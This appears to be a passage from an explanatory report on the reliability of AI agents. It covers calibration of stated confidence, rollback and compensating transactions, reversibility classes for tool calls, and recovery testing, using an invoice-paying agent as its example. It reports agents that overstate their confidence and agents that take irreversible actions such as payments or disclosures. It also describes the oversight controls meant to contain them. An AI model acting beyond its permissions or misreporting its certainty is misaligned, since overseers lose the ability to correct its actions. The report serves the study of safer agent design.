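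Reasoning models also tend to state high confidence. For *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each of a large set of mathematics questions from three small reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the answers came with a stated confidence below 50%, and even for wrong answers, the stated confidence clustered at a few high values.

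The researchers then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward of *z* − (*c* − *z*)², where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier penalty, so the model should score higher by stating low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not rise, probably because this kind of training learns only from the confidence figures the model produces, and it rarely produced low ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. When Wang, Luo and colleagues first trained the model on examples that used the whole range of confidence figures, both calibration and discrimination improved with all five reward methods they tried.

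### Why studies disagree about the best signal

Some studies find token probabilities more reliable than stated confidence, and others find the reverse. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that the choice of measurement alone can produce this disagreement. Kim and Kang tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on each of four sets of questions. For each answer, they kept the wording, stated confidence and grade the same, and changed only the text in front of the answer when they read its token probabilities.

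Token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.57 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.76 when it followed the prompt that had produced it, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. Measured by ECE, the better of the two signals became the worse one in 8 of the 20 combinations, by more than chance would explain. The average token probability rose from 15% to 73%, so a threshold that works with one prompt can be useless with another. Most of the change came from the instructions in the prompt, and the position of the answer mattered little.

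Kim and Kang also found weaknesses in stated confidence. When they supplied the answers, the models' stated confidence was on average only 5.6 points higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one, and it was the same for both in 46% of pairs. Merely writing a correct answer in its more usual form raised confidence by 11 points. The study did not cover commercial models or models that reason before answering.

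Studies also differ in what they score. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scored the final answers of agents that had made dozens of web searches, while Marashian and colleagues scored the individual words and tokens of a translation.

| Study | What it scored | Models | Which signal did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kang | Short factual answers | Five small open models | By AUROC, stated confidence after a bare question, token probabilities after the original prompt |
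| Merdjanovska and colleagues | Category labels | Qwen3-32B | Stated confidence by AUROC (0.66 against 0.62); token probabilities by accuracy after setting cases aside (0.72 against 0.71) |
| Li and colleagues | Final answers of long searches | Five open models, 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters | Stated confidence at the last step; it usually beat agreement among eight runs too |
| Marashian and colleagues | Parts of a translation | Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B | Similar at finding errors; one token-based measure was better calibrated |

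The second row shows that changing the metric can reverse the result, even with the same model and answers. Token probabilities take many different values, which helps when the test involves finding a good threshold. The wholesaler should therefore test the signals on its own invoices with its own prompt, and compare them by how many wrong payments each would catch for a given amount of checking.

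### Calibrating on one's own cases

Model providers rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Even if a provider published a figure for general knowledge questions, it would be a poor guide to how well calibrated the model is on questions about the wholesaler's suppliers.

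To calibrate the agent itself, the wholesaler can have a clerk check a few hundred recent matches. It can then group them by stated confidence, as it would with match scores, or fit a curve. A common choice of curve, Platt scaling, first converts the stated probability *p* into log-odds, *s* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The corrected probability is

1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*))

where *a* and *b* are the values that best fit the checked cases. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0, a stated 95% becomes 81% and a stated 60% becomes 55%. The wholesaler should test the curve on matches that it did not use for the fitting. In a group of 200 test cases of which 95% are right, the margin of error is about 3 points either way.

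Such a correction can greatly reduce calibration error without making the estimates better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents judged finished repairs on 100 software tasks. Agents using GPT-5.2-Codex put the chance of success at 73% on average, but only 35% of the repairs worked. Platt scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUROC stayed at 0.58 because the scaling leaves the cases in the same order. The corrected estimates were close to those of an agent that states its average for every task.

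A correction that works in June may fail by December, for instance because the mix of invoices has changed. Suppose the agent matches 98% of ordinary invoices correctly but only 68% of those from suppliers with a near-twin in the file. If near-twins make up a tenth of the invoices, 95% of all matches are right. If the wholesaler buys another company and their share rises to three-tenths, only 89% are right, although the agent hasn't changed and may state the same confidence as before. A new model snapshot or a reworded prompt can also invalidate the correction, so either should trigger a fresh check.

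Missing outcomes are harder to deal with. For example, a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Suppose it approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 570 of them repay. The repayment rate is 95% among those approved, but the rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 57% to 97%, depending on how many of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid. A model calibrated only on the approved loans may be badly wrong about the kind of applicant the lender usually refuses, which matters if the lender considers relaxing its rules.

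The lender can estimate how many of the refused applicants would have repaid by lending to a few of them at random and accepting some bad loans. If it lends to 20 of the 400 and 14 repay, it can estimate that about 280 of the 400 would have repaid, though a sample of 20 leaves a wide margin of error.

The wholesaler has a milder version of the problem. A clerk corrects the matches that the system blocks, so their outcomes are known, but a payment that went through counts as right until somebody complains. Some errors never produce a complaint. For example, a firm that is paid twice may keep quiet. The wholesaler therefore needs to check a random sample of completed payments too, and to wait for late complaints before counting recent payments as right.

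### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a list of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, instead of attaching a probability to one answer. Suppose the wholesaler wants 90%, has 99 checked invoices, and has a model that gives each supplier in the file a probability. For each checked invoice, the wholesaler calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right supplier. It sorts the 99 results from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. If that value is 0.75, the list for a new invoice contains every supplier to which the model gives at least 25%. The wholesaler can treat a list with one name as a clear match and ask a person to decide when the list contains both Northgates.

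The lists contain the right supplier at least 90% of the time even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but poor probabilities make the lists longer. The guarantee assumes that the checked invoices and the new ones are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mix in no special order. If the mix changes, the guarantee no longer holds. The 90% is also an average over all invoices, so the lists could miss the right supplier on every invoice from a near-twin, as long as those invoices make up no more than a tenth of the total.

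### From one answer to a chain of steps

When an agent takes many steps to reach a result, being sure of each step is different from being sure of the result. Paying the Northgate invoice took eight steps, from reading the PDF to sending the money. If each step has a 98% chance of being right, errors are independent, and any single error makes the payment wrong, then the chance of a correct payment is 0.98⁸, or 85%. With 20 steps, it would be 67%. If later steps correct half of the errors, the chance for eight steps rises to about 92%.

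Real chains can be less accurate than this calculation suggests. Some of Sánchez's questions needed two linked look-ups and some needed five. With irrelevant documents in the folder, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 92% of the two-step questions correctly. That implies about 96% accuracy per step, and so about 80% for five independent steps of the same difficulty, but it answered only 38% of the five-step questions correctly. The five-step questions may have been harder at every step, and there were only seven of them, each asked three times.

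An agent can also state its confidence as it works, which might allow someone to stop a failing run early. Li and colleagues tested this on three sets of difficult research questions. At the last step, stated confidence separated successes from failures well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any token-based measure had an AUROC above 0.60. The agents' average stated confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, although only 31% of the runs succeeded.

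The researchers attribute this to agents often abandoning one line of search for another, so a confidence figure given halfway through may refer to an approach the agent later drops. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one such change. Agents change direction less often in command-line tasks, because their earlier commands have already altered files. Consistent with this explanation, confidence stated halfway through those tasks was more informative, with AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.78.

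Kaddour and colleagues found much weaker discrimination at the end of a task, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58 for the three models they tested. Their reviewing agents could read the repaired code but not run tests, whereas Li's command-line agents saw the results of their own commands. That may account for much of the gap, although the tasks and models also differed. Telling the reviewers to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence, but GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by nearly the same amount for good and bad repairs, so the instruction did not help to tell them apart.

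Better early warnings may require training a model to give them. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent when the confidence it states at each step predicts the outcome of the task. It reports that even a weak agent's stated confidence became a reliable early signal. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead trains a separate predictor on the record of the whole run, including how uncertain the agent was in the early steps and how its confidence changed. Both methods need completed runs with known outcomes. Collecting these takes a lot of work when a person has to judge each run, as the wholesaler's clerk would have to do for payments.

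## What makes a decision reversible?

"Rollback" can mean at least three things in an AI system: returning to an earlier version of the model, restoring data that the system changed, or undoing a decision's effects on people and outside organisations. A company may be able to do one of these but not the others.

On day nine the wholesaler could switch the agent back to the model it used before the weekend. That might change how the agent handles the next day's invoices, but the repair firm would still have the $18,400. Restoring the ledger from a copy made before the payment would make things worse, because the ledger would then show money that is no longer in the bank and would lack every other entry made since. The right correction is a new entry showing that the repair firm owes $18,400. Even then, Northgate Millwork Inc. would still be waiting for its money and may have stopped deliveries.

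The wholesaler can also rewind the agent by deleting recent steps from its context, which is the text the model works from. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, point out that this is always possible, whereas changes to the outside world are only partly reversible. Rewinding the agent to just before the payment doesn't undo the transfer, but its context no longer includes the transfer, so it may pay again.

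Public descriptions of agents contain little about recovery of any kind. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 research papers, technical documents and similar sources. Controls on the agent's use of tools were clearly visible in 40 of them, but recovery in only two. The sample was not representative, and a product may have recovery features that its documents leave out.

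### Transactions, checkpoints and sagas

A database can undo a failed transaction cleanly because it controls everything the transaction changed. Restoring a checkpoint, a saved copy of a system's state at one moment, also undoes later changes cleanly, but only to the state it covers. Neither is much help with a process that takes days and involves several organisations.

Long database transactions tie up resources and delay shorter ones. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga, and letting other work run in between. The database system guarantees that either every step finishes or compensating transactions amend what the saga has already done. Each step needs a compensating transaction, and these normally run in reverse order.

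Compensation doesn't necessarily return everything to its earlier state. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. The shop may give a refund or store credit. But the sale may also have triggered an order for new stock and put the customer on a mailing list, and the shop has to decide whether to reverse those effects too. The paper also covers transactions "committed erroneously", where the system followed its own rules but later information shows that the decision was a mistake. The Northgate payment is one of these.

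A simplified version of that payment has four steps.

| Step | Action | Compensating step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mark invoice 7731 as paid, so that nobody pays it twice | Mark it as unpaid |
| 2 | Record in the ledger that $18,400 left the bank | Add an opposite entry |
| 3 | Send $18,400 to the repair firm | Reverse the transfer |
| 4 | Email the repair firm a payment notice | Email a correction |

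If the bank rejects the transfer at step 3, nothing has happened outside the wholesaler. The system adds the opposite ledger entry and marks the invoice as unpaid, which returns it to its starting state apart from two extra lines in the ledger.

Suppose that all four steps succeed and Northgate Millwork Inc. asks about its money three days later. The system emails the correction and tries to reverse the transfer. Nacha, which writes the rules for ACH payments, allows the reversal of a payment to the wrong receiver if the reversal reaches the receiver's bank within five banking days of settlement. But according to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), that bank does not have to process the reversal and may return it if the account has insufficient funds. Suppose the repair firm has already spent the money, so its bank returns the reversal.

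The system needs to mark the invoice as unpaid, record $18,400 as owed by the repair firm and hand the case to a person. Carrying on to the next compensating step, an opposite ledger entry, would wrongly show that the money had come back, and stopping at this point would leave the invoice looking paid. Each compensating step therefore has to depend on whether the previous one worked.

Korth and colleagues require a compensating transaction to complete once it has started, which is reasonable inside one database. The wholesaler can't guarantee this when another firm's bank decides whether to return the money. According to Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* (2024), the wholesaler's bank can ask for the money back for any reason, and the receiving bank must answer within ten banking days but can refuse.

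Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software designers, recommends that a system record its progress so that a failed compensation can resume where it stopped. The system should also retry steps that fail temporarily and alert a person when retries don't work. Each step should be safe to repeat. If the wholesaler's system gets no reply to a reversal request and sends it again, the bank should treat both messages as one request, or it might take the money twice.

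The order of the original steps matters too. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls the point of no return the "pivot". The wholesaler should treat the transfer as its pivot and put every check before it, including a comparison of tax numbers. Steps after the pivot, such as sending the payment notice, should be ones the system can retry until they succeed.

Sagas are harder to use with AI agents because an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a developer can't write out every possible recovery in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that handles this by logging each tool call and its result. If a task fails and neither a retry nor an alternative tool works, the software looks up the tool that reverses each completed call, such as "cancelFlight" for "bookFlight". It works backwards through the calls,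 taking details such as the booking reference from the log, so the model doesn't have to plan the recovery. If a compensating step fails, the software reports the error to the user.

If the software finds no compensating tool, however, it assumes that the original call had no side effects. The researchers acknowledge that this is a simplification. It would be dangerous for the wholesaler, because if a developer forgot to declare a way to reverse payments, the system would skip them during a rollback. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses a safer rule, which is that any policy permitting an action with side effects must also specify how to compensate for it. The paper notes that some actions, such as sending an email, have no true inverse, and that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's actions may require coordination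 with the others.

### Five classes of reversibility

To treat reversible and irreversible actions differently, a deployer first has to label them. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) define five "Reversibility Classes" for tool calls and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each. The last column of the table below adds examples from the wholesaler.

| Class | Definition | Suggested policy | Example |
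|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent, within a declared boundary | Act | Look up a supplier |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the agent's principal can write it back, and nobody outside the principal's control has observed the change | Act, then notify | Change the date on a private draft, with the old date saved |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Place an order that the wholesaler can cancel for a fixed fee |
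| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. Changes to access, credentials, availability or physical things also belong here | Ask every time | Pay a supplier by ACH transfer |
| R4, irreversible | The call discloses information, destroys something beyond recovery or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate for | Never act without explicit authorisation | Email one supplier's prices to a competitor |

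The "principal" is whoever's authority the agent acts under, so the same action can belong to different classes for different principals. Overwriting a supplier record, for example, can belong to one class for a clerk who can't restore the old record and another for an administrator who can. The classes describe calls that work as requested, not tool malfunctions. They measure how well someone can recover from an action, not how much harm it does. Cancelling a patient's operation might be compensable because the hospital can book another date, but the delay could still be serious.

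R1 requires exact restoration, which depends on three conditions. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, either in an accessible version history or in a copy made before the action. The principal must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. No outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose the agent replaces a supplier's bank account number in the wholesaler's file. An audit log containing the old number meets only the first condition. Giving the agent permission to restore that number meets the second. But if a payment goes out to the new account before anyone notices, restoring the old number corrects the file without recovering the payment.

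The third condition explains why disclosure is always R4. If the agent emails a competitor the prices Northgate charges, the wholesaler can delete its copy of the email and perhaps persuade the competitor to delete its copy too, but the competitor's staff still know the prices. A backup can't help, because the wholesaler never lost any data.

The boundary of disclosure is less clear because many ordinary changes also notify someone, such as an email telling a colleague that a shared document has changed. Waghmare and Sufi classify these actions by how recoverable the document is and ignore the notification. They admit that another reviewer could reasonably count the notification and choose a higher class.

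### How reliable are the labels?

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software.

| Class | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 333 | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 3.4% |
| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 7.3% |
| R4, irreversible | 115 | 21.5% |

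Most of the tools only read information. Of the 203 that change something, more than half are in the irreversible class, and only 31 allow exact restoration. A tool's class reflects its broadest effect, but other rules can lower the class for particular inputs. For example, a database tool may be able to delete records, but a simple query that only reads them could get a lower class. The classifier treats any tool it doesn't recognise as R4, whereas Perera and colleagues assume the opposite.

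These labels are drafts written with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, leaving two undecided for lack of evidence. Sufi agreed with the draft labels on 75 tools, rated 67 as harder to reverse and rated six as easier. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft labels put in R1, but Sufi put only two tools in that class. The ratings differed partly because of assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could perform the recovery.

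This check was not independent, because Sufi is one of the paper's two authors, and for 139 of the 148 tools the review consisted of approving AI-proposed ratings in batches. The 51% match rate also isn't an estimate for the whole registry, because the sample included every tool in the two small middle classes but only 34 of the 333 in R0. Still, one of the scheme's authors reached a different class for about half the sample, so a deployer shouldn't copy the labels without examining its own tools.

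MCP lets a tool's maker attach hints, such as whether the tool only reads data, can destroy data or interacts with the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi found hints for 481 tools and converted them into classes. These classes differed from the registry's for 118 tools, and for 61 of those the difference changed whether an agent would have to ask before acting. One cause is that the hints can't express compensation, so they never put a tool in R2. Nobody has established whether the hints or the registry is right more often.

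### Another taxonomy, and a ratio

*Revisable by Design* considers reversibility when a user changes the instructions while an agent is working. Zhai and colleagues divide actions into four classes. Idempotent actions, in their definition, leave the world unchanged. Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable. Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only one that costs too much.

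These classes resemble R0, R1, R2 and R4, but none matches R3. A bank transfer that the wholesaler might recover with enough phone calls must therefore be classed as compensable or irreversible, and Zhai and colleagues class settled payments as irreversible. Their test for reversibility is also looser. They count creating a file as reversible because someone can delete it, while Waghmare and Sufi would also check whether any outsider had read it.

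The two schemes differ most clearly on email. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary computer screens, takes a similar view of mistaken notifications. Waghmare and Sufi put an email that delivers content to outsiders in R4, and *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) also treats sending email as irreversible. Each position makes sense for some emails. A correction can fix a wrong delivery date if it arrives before anyone acts on the date, but it can't undo the leak of someone's salary.

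Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio for a task:

ρ = (number of available tools that are idempotent or reversible) / (number of available tools)

If the wholesaler's agent has ten tools and only two, for emailing suppliers and sending payments, fall outside those two classes, its ratio is 0.8. The paper argues that a task with a low ratio is harder to adapt when the user's instructions change. It also states that a run of *n* steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × *n* actions with unavoidable costs. For 20 steps and a ratio of 0.8, that is at least four.

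An agent need not use all its tools equally often, so that conclusion doesn't follow. It could read records 18 times, send one email and make one payment, which is two such actions instead of four. The wholesaler could also raise the ratio to 0.9 by adding ten read-only tools, but the payment would be no easier to undo. The ratio describes the tools an agent has, and a deployer would learn more by counting the actions it takes.

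*POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) instead scores a series of actions by its least reversible step, so one irreversible step gives the whole series a score of zero. This fits the wholesaler's problem better, since 19 harmless steps don't make up for an irrecoverable transfer. But if all payments were classed as irreversible, a $40 payment and an $18,400 payment would both score zero, so the wholesaler would still need a separate measure of how much is at stake.

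### How often do agents take irreversible actions?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how often AI agents take irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. The company had its own model, Claude, classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through its public interface. About 8,000 of them, or 0.8%, appeared to be irreversible.

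Because so few calls were labelled irreversible, even a low error rate could badly distort the figure. If Claude wrongly gave that label to one in 200 of the reversible calls, more than half of the 0.8% would be mistakes. It could also have missed many irreversible calls. Anthropic compared the classifications with internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented its staff from inspecting customers' data by hand. Some of the actions may also have been simulated. For instance, Anthropic can't tell whether a financial trade that Claude ordered ever took place.

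Claude also judged each call without seeing how it fitted with the others. Changing a supplier's bank details looks reversible on its own, but it may lead to an irreversible payment an hour later. Even if only a small share of calls are irreversible, a large share of tasks can include one. If irreversible calls occurred at random, 55% of tasks with 100 calls would include at least one.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. Sampling individual calls also gives more weight to jobs with many steps, such as repeated edits to code. An agent that pays invoices could therefore have a much higher rate of irreversible actions. The data come from one provider and run only to early 2026, and Anthropic expected agents to spread into higher-stakes work.

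Comparing Anthropic's 0.8% with the 21.5% of tools that Waghmare and Sufi put in R4 doesn't show that agents avoid irreversible tools, because the first figure is a share of calls and the second is a share of tools. If two of an agent's ten tools are irreversible and it uses them for eight calls in every 1,000, then 20% of its tools and 0.8% of its calls are irreversible. The share of calls could be that low simply because the agent needs to read a lot before it acts. Their registry also covers a different set of tools, classes each one by its broadest effect and has its own definition of irreversible.

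### Designing for undo

A deployer can make many decisions easier to reverse by changing the process around them, without changing the model.

**Delayed commitment** keeps an action from taking effect until the system has checked it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that applies an agent's local changes to a separate copy and holds outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. At the end of the task, the software checks everything together, then either releases it all or discards it all. In one example, an agent reads an error log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable by itself, but the full sequence shows that the message may reveal the key. After the software releases a message, people can only audit what happened or compensate for it.

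The wholesaler could hold its payments until four o'clock each afternoon and check them as a group, but the hold would help only if the checks could detect a problem. Holding the Northgate payment for six hours and then showing the same green tick would not have stopped it. Comparing tax numbers would have stopped it, and so would a rule to query any supplier that the wholesaler hadn't paid in two years.

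With **soft deletion**, the system hides a record but keeps it for a set period. If the wholesaler had kept both originals when someone merged two supplier records last spring, a clerk could separate them again. As with decision records, the period has to be long enough for people to notice mistakes, which might take a year for a rarely used supplier. The agent also shouldn't have permission to permanently delete the hidden records.

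**Capturing the earlier state** means saving a copy just before a change. Waghmare and Sufi allow a deployer to lower an action to R1 if it declares what it will save, how to restore it and how long it will keep the copy. The system must confirm that the copy exists before the agent acts. Otherwise, the action returns to its original class. A deployer can't use a saved copy to lower the class of a payment or a disclosure.

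Restoring a whole record from a saved copy can also erase other people's work. If the agent changes a supplier's address on Monday and a clerk updates the phone number on Tuesday, restoring the copy saved before the agent's change also removes the clerk's update. It is safer to restore only the address, after checking that nobody has changed it since.

**Cancellation windows** give people time to withdraw a decision after it takes effect. For payments, the wholesaler chooses the window when it chooses the payment method. An ACH transfer has the five-day limit for reversals, but Visions Federal Credit Union warns customers in *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account* that instant payments through the RTP and FedNow networks are final. Using ACH for a first payment to a supplier, or the first in a long time, delays the payment by a day or two but leaves some chance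 of recovering the money.

A reversal window is useful only if someone discovers the error before it closes. As soon as it pays, the wholesaler could email the last four digits of the receiving account to the address on the original invoice, rather than wait for the right supplier to complain. Northgate Millwork Inc. would probably have spotted the wrong account the same day. If the invoice itself could be fraudulent, the notice should go to a contact the wholesaler has already verified.

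The screen for undoing a decision should also show what it can and can't undo. In *Task-State Governance*, a preview lists the steps that the system would restore and marks the effects that it can't undo automatically. For the Northgate payment, such a preview could show that the system would reopen the invoice, but that the money would stay with the repair firm until the firm's bank agreed to return it.

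**Separate authority over backups** protects the other measures. If the agent's account can delete both the supplier file and its backups, a single mistake can make the loss permanent. The account should be able to create backups but not delete them or shorten their retention period. Deleting backups should require an account the agent can't use and, preferably, a waiting period during which an administrator can cancel a mistaken request. The agent also shouldn't be able to read administrators' passwords or access keys, because it could use them to do whatever an administrator can.

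## How is reversibility tested, and what have failures shown?

An undo command shows that somebody planned for recovery, but the recovery may still fail. Kang and colleagues, whose software predicts how an agent could undo an action, call each prediction a hypothesis, "not proof that recovery will succeed". To find out whether recovery works, an organisation has to make a deliberate mistake in a copy of its system and try to reverse it.

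### A recovery test, step by step

Suppose the wholesaler wants to know whether it can recover when its agent enters the wrong bank account for a supplier. A test could go like this:

1. Choose the action, and write down how the wholesaler expects to reverse it, who will do so and what counts as success.
2. Record the state of everything the action could affect, including the supplier file, the ledger, the queue of payments and the outgoing email.
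3. Have the agent make the change through its usual account and tools.
4. Let other legitimate work happen. For example, one clerk updates the supplier's phone number and another enters a new invoice.
5. Reverse the agent's change, using only the people, permissions and backups that would be available on an ordinary day.
6. Compare the result with the state that would exist if the clerks had done their work and the agent had done nothing.

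For the last step, the tester can do only the clerks' work on a second copy of the system and compare the result of the reversal with that copy. Any difference is either a leftover effect of the agent's action or damage to the clerks' work. It is easy to make the mistake of comparing the result with the starting state, which doesn't include the clerks' work, so a perfect match would mean that the reversal had erased it.

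If a clerk has since sent the supplier's payment to the wrong account, the test should also check that the recovery procedure detects the payment and refers the case to a person.

The table shows five useful measures, with invented results from 50 trials.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share recovered | Trials in which the agent's change was gone and all other work was intact | 41 of 50 (82%) |
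| Time to recover | Time from the mistake to a working system, including the time it took to notice | Median 25 minutes, longest 9 hours |
| Data lost | Work missing because the newest usable copy was too old | 14 hours of edits in each of 2 trials |
| Leftover effects | Anything the reversal left behind | A notification email to the supplier in 3 trials |
| Later work destroyed | Legitimate changes that the reversal removed | A new phone number in 4 trials |

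A procedure may also stop safely and leave the decision to a person. This outcome deserves a separate count because it is neither a recovery nor a damaging failure. The number of trials matters too, because even if the wholesaler recovered in 30 out of 30 trials, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 10%.

### What happens when somebody else has edited the file

Waghmare and Sufi, who devised the five reversibility classes, ran such tests on small text files. An edit represented the agent's action, and in some trials another writer then changed the same file. They compared three recovery policies. The simplest restores the whole saved copy, and a more cautious one does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, uses the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to identify which changes to remove.

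They tried each policy in four situations on four files, which makes 48 observations. Every combination gave the same result on all four files.

| Situation | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Recovers the file | Recovers the file | Recovers the file |
| Later edit to another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Stops and keeps the later edit | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
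| Later edit to the same line | Erases the later edit | Stops and keeps the later edit | Stops and keeps the later edit |
| No saved copy available | Blocks the agent's edit | Blocks the agent's edit | Blocks the agent's edit |

Restoring the whole copy recovered the exact starting file in all 12 trials where a copy existed, but it destroyed a colleague's newer work in eight of them. A test that only compared the result with the starting file would have given this policy a perfect score and failed the three-way merge in the four trials where the merge was correct.

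A merge can produce nonsense even when the edits don't overlap. If the agent changes a price in one paragraph and a colleague then calculates a total from it in another, removing the agent's edit leaves a total that no longer matches the price.

### Version histories and databases

Waghmare and Sufi also tested six tools for Git, which keeps the version history of software, and SQLite, a small database. They tried 16 scenarios with two texts each, for 32 observations. Most of the simple cases worked. For example, cancelling an ordinary commit (a saved version in Git) restored the earlier state, including uncommitted changes.

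The same command cancels the latest commit, so if a colleague had committed after the agent, it removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on the disk, but someone would have had to notice the problem and commit the file again. A check that stopped the undo if anyone had committed since the agent prevented this.

Undoing a commit that completed a merge of two lines of work restored the files, but not Git's record that a merge was in progress. The pair had labelled the commit tool as restorable in their registry, so their experiment showed that the label was missing a condition.

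In SQLite, deleting a table, the obvious way to undo its creation, also erased a row that another user had added to it, although the database then matched its starting state exactly. The tool for changing records made each change permanent before reporting back, so a later rollback command had nothing to cancel.

Saving the old values beforehand gave a better way to reverse the change. The researchers wrote an update that restored the old value only if the record still held the agent's value. It corrected the agent's change, kept later changes to other records and did nothing if someone had since changed the same record.

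### Closed tabs and lost drafts

An agent that operates web pages can lose someone's work by closing a tab that contains an unsaved draft. Waghmare and Sufi reopened closed tabs in three browsers to test whether drafts came back. The table shows the results.

| Where the draft was | Chromium | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, never saved | Full draft | Full draft | Nothing |
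| Text box that the page saved locally at every edit | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| Text box that the page saved locally after the first edit only | Full draft | Full draft | First edit only |
| Editor with formatting, never saved | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Whether a draft survived also depended on how the user returned to the page. Opening the page afresh instead of reopening the tab lost unsaved drafts in all three browsers. Restarting Chromium or Firefox with a new user profile lost even the locally saved drafts. These results show that no one can tell whether "close tab" is reversible without knowing how the page saves its text and how the user will try to get it back. The browsers ran under different set-ups, so the results don't show that Safari itself caused the difference between them.

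All these experiments used invented text and cases that the researchers chose to test particular claims, so they show how recovery can fail but not how often it does. The edits also came one after another, so the experiments did not cover someone changing a file during recovery, which could easily happen in a busy office.

### STRATUS and its undo agent

Reliable undo may also make an agent better at its job, because it can reverse an action that made matters worse and try again. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a group of AI agents that repair faults in cloud services. One agent detects a failure, another diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair and an undo agent reverses repairs that don't work.

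The system records the current state before each attempt, which can include up to 20 commands. Afterwards it calculates how bad the situation is:

severity = *w*₁ × (number of alerts) + *w*₂ × (number of broken service commitments) + *w*₃ × (number of unhealthy machines)

The weights are positive numbers chosen in advance. If the severity is no higher than before, the system keeps the changes. Otherwise, the undo agent works backwards through a list of the commands and returns each affected part to its recorded state. The system is designed to block commands it can't reverse or to replace them with ones it can. For instance, it moves a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

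The researchers gave STRATUS, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, 13 simulated faults to repair. They then removed parts of the system to see what those parts contributed.

| Version | Faults repaired | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15%) | 1.2 minutes | $0.16 |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 (23%) | 20 minutes | $0.93 |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 of 13 (69%) | 14 minutes | $0.88 |

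Retrying helped very little unless the system first undid the failed attempt. Without undo, each new attempt had to deal with both the original fault and any damage from the last one. Thirteen faults is a small sample, but the gap is large. The best of the other agents tested with GPT-4o repaired six.

On a second set of 18 faults, STRATUS repaired nine, but eight of those repairs relied on a quirk of the simulation, in which restarting a failed component made the fault disappear. A real fault, such as a wrong setting, would often survive a restart.

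The success rates count repaired faults, so they don't measure how accurately the undo agent restored the earlier state. The design assumes that restoration is exact and that only one agent changes the system at a time, so it doesn't address the problem of a colleague's later work. The researchers acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult when an application keeps its own data or deals with outside systems.

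They also prove that, under these assumptions, no attempt leaves the severity higher than it was at the start. But service may get worse for customers before the undo finishes. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty update raises the severity from 15 to 30 before the undo agent brings it back to 15. The severity score counts alerts and broken machines, so it could stay the same if a repair leaves the service running with the wrong data.

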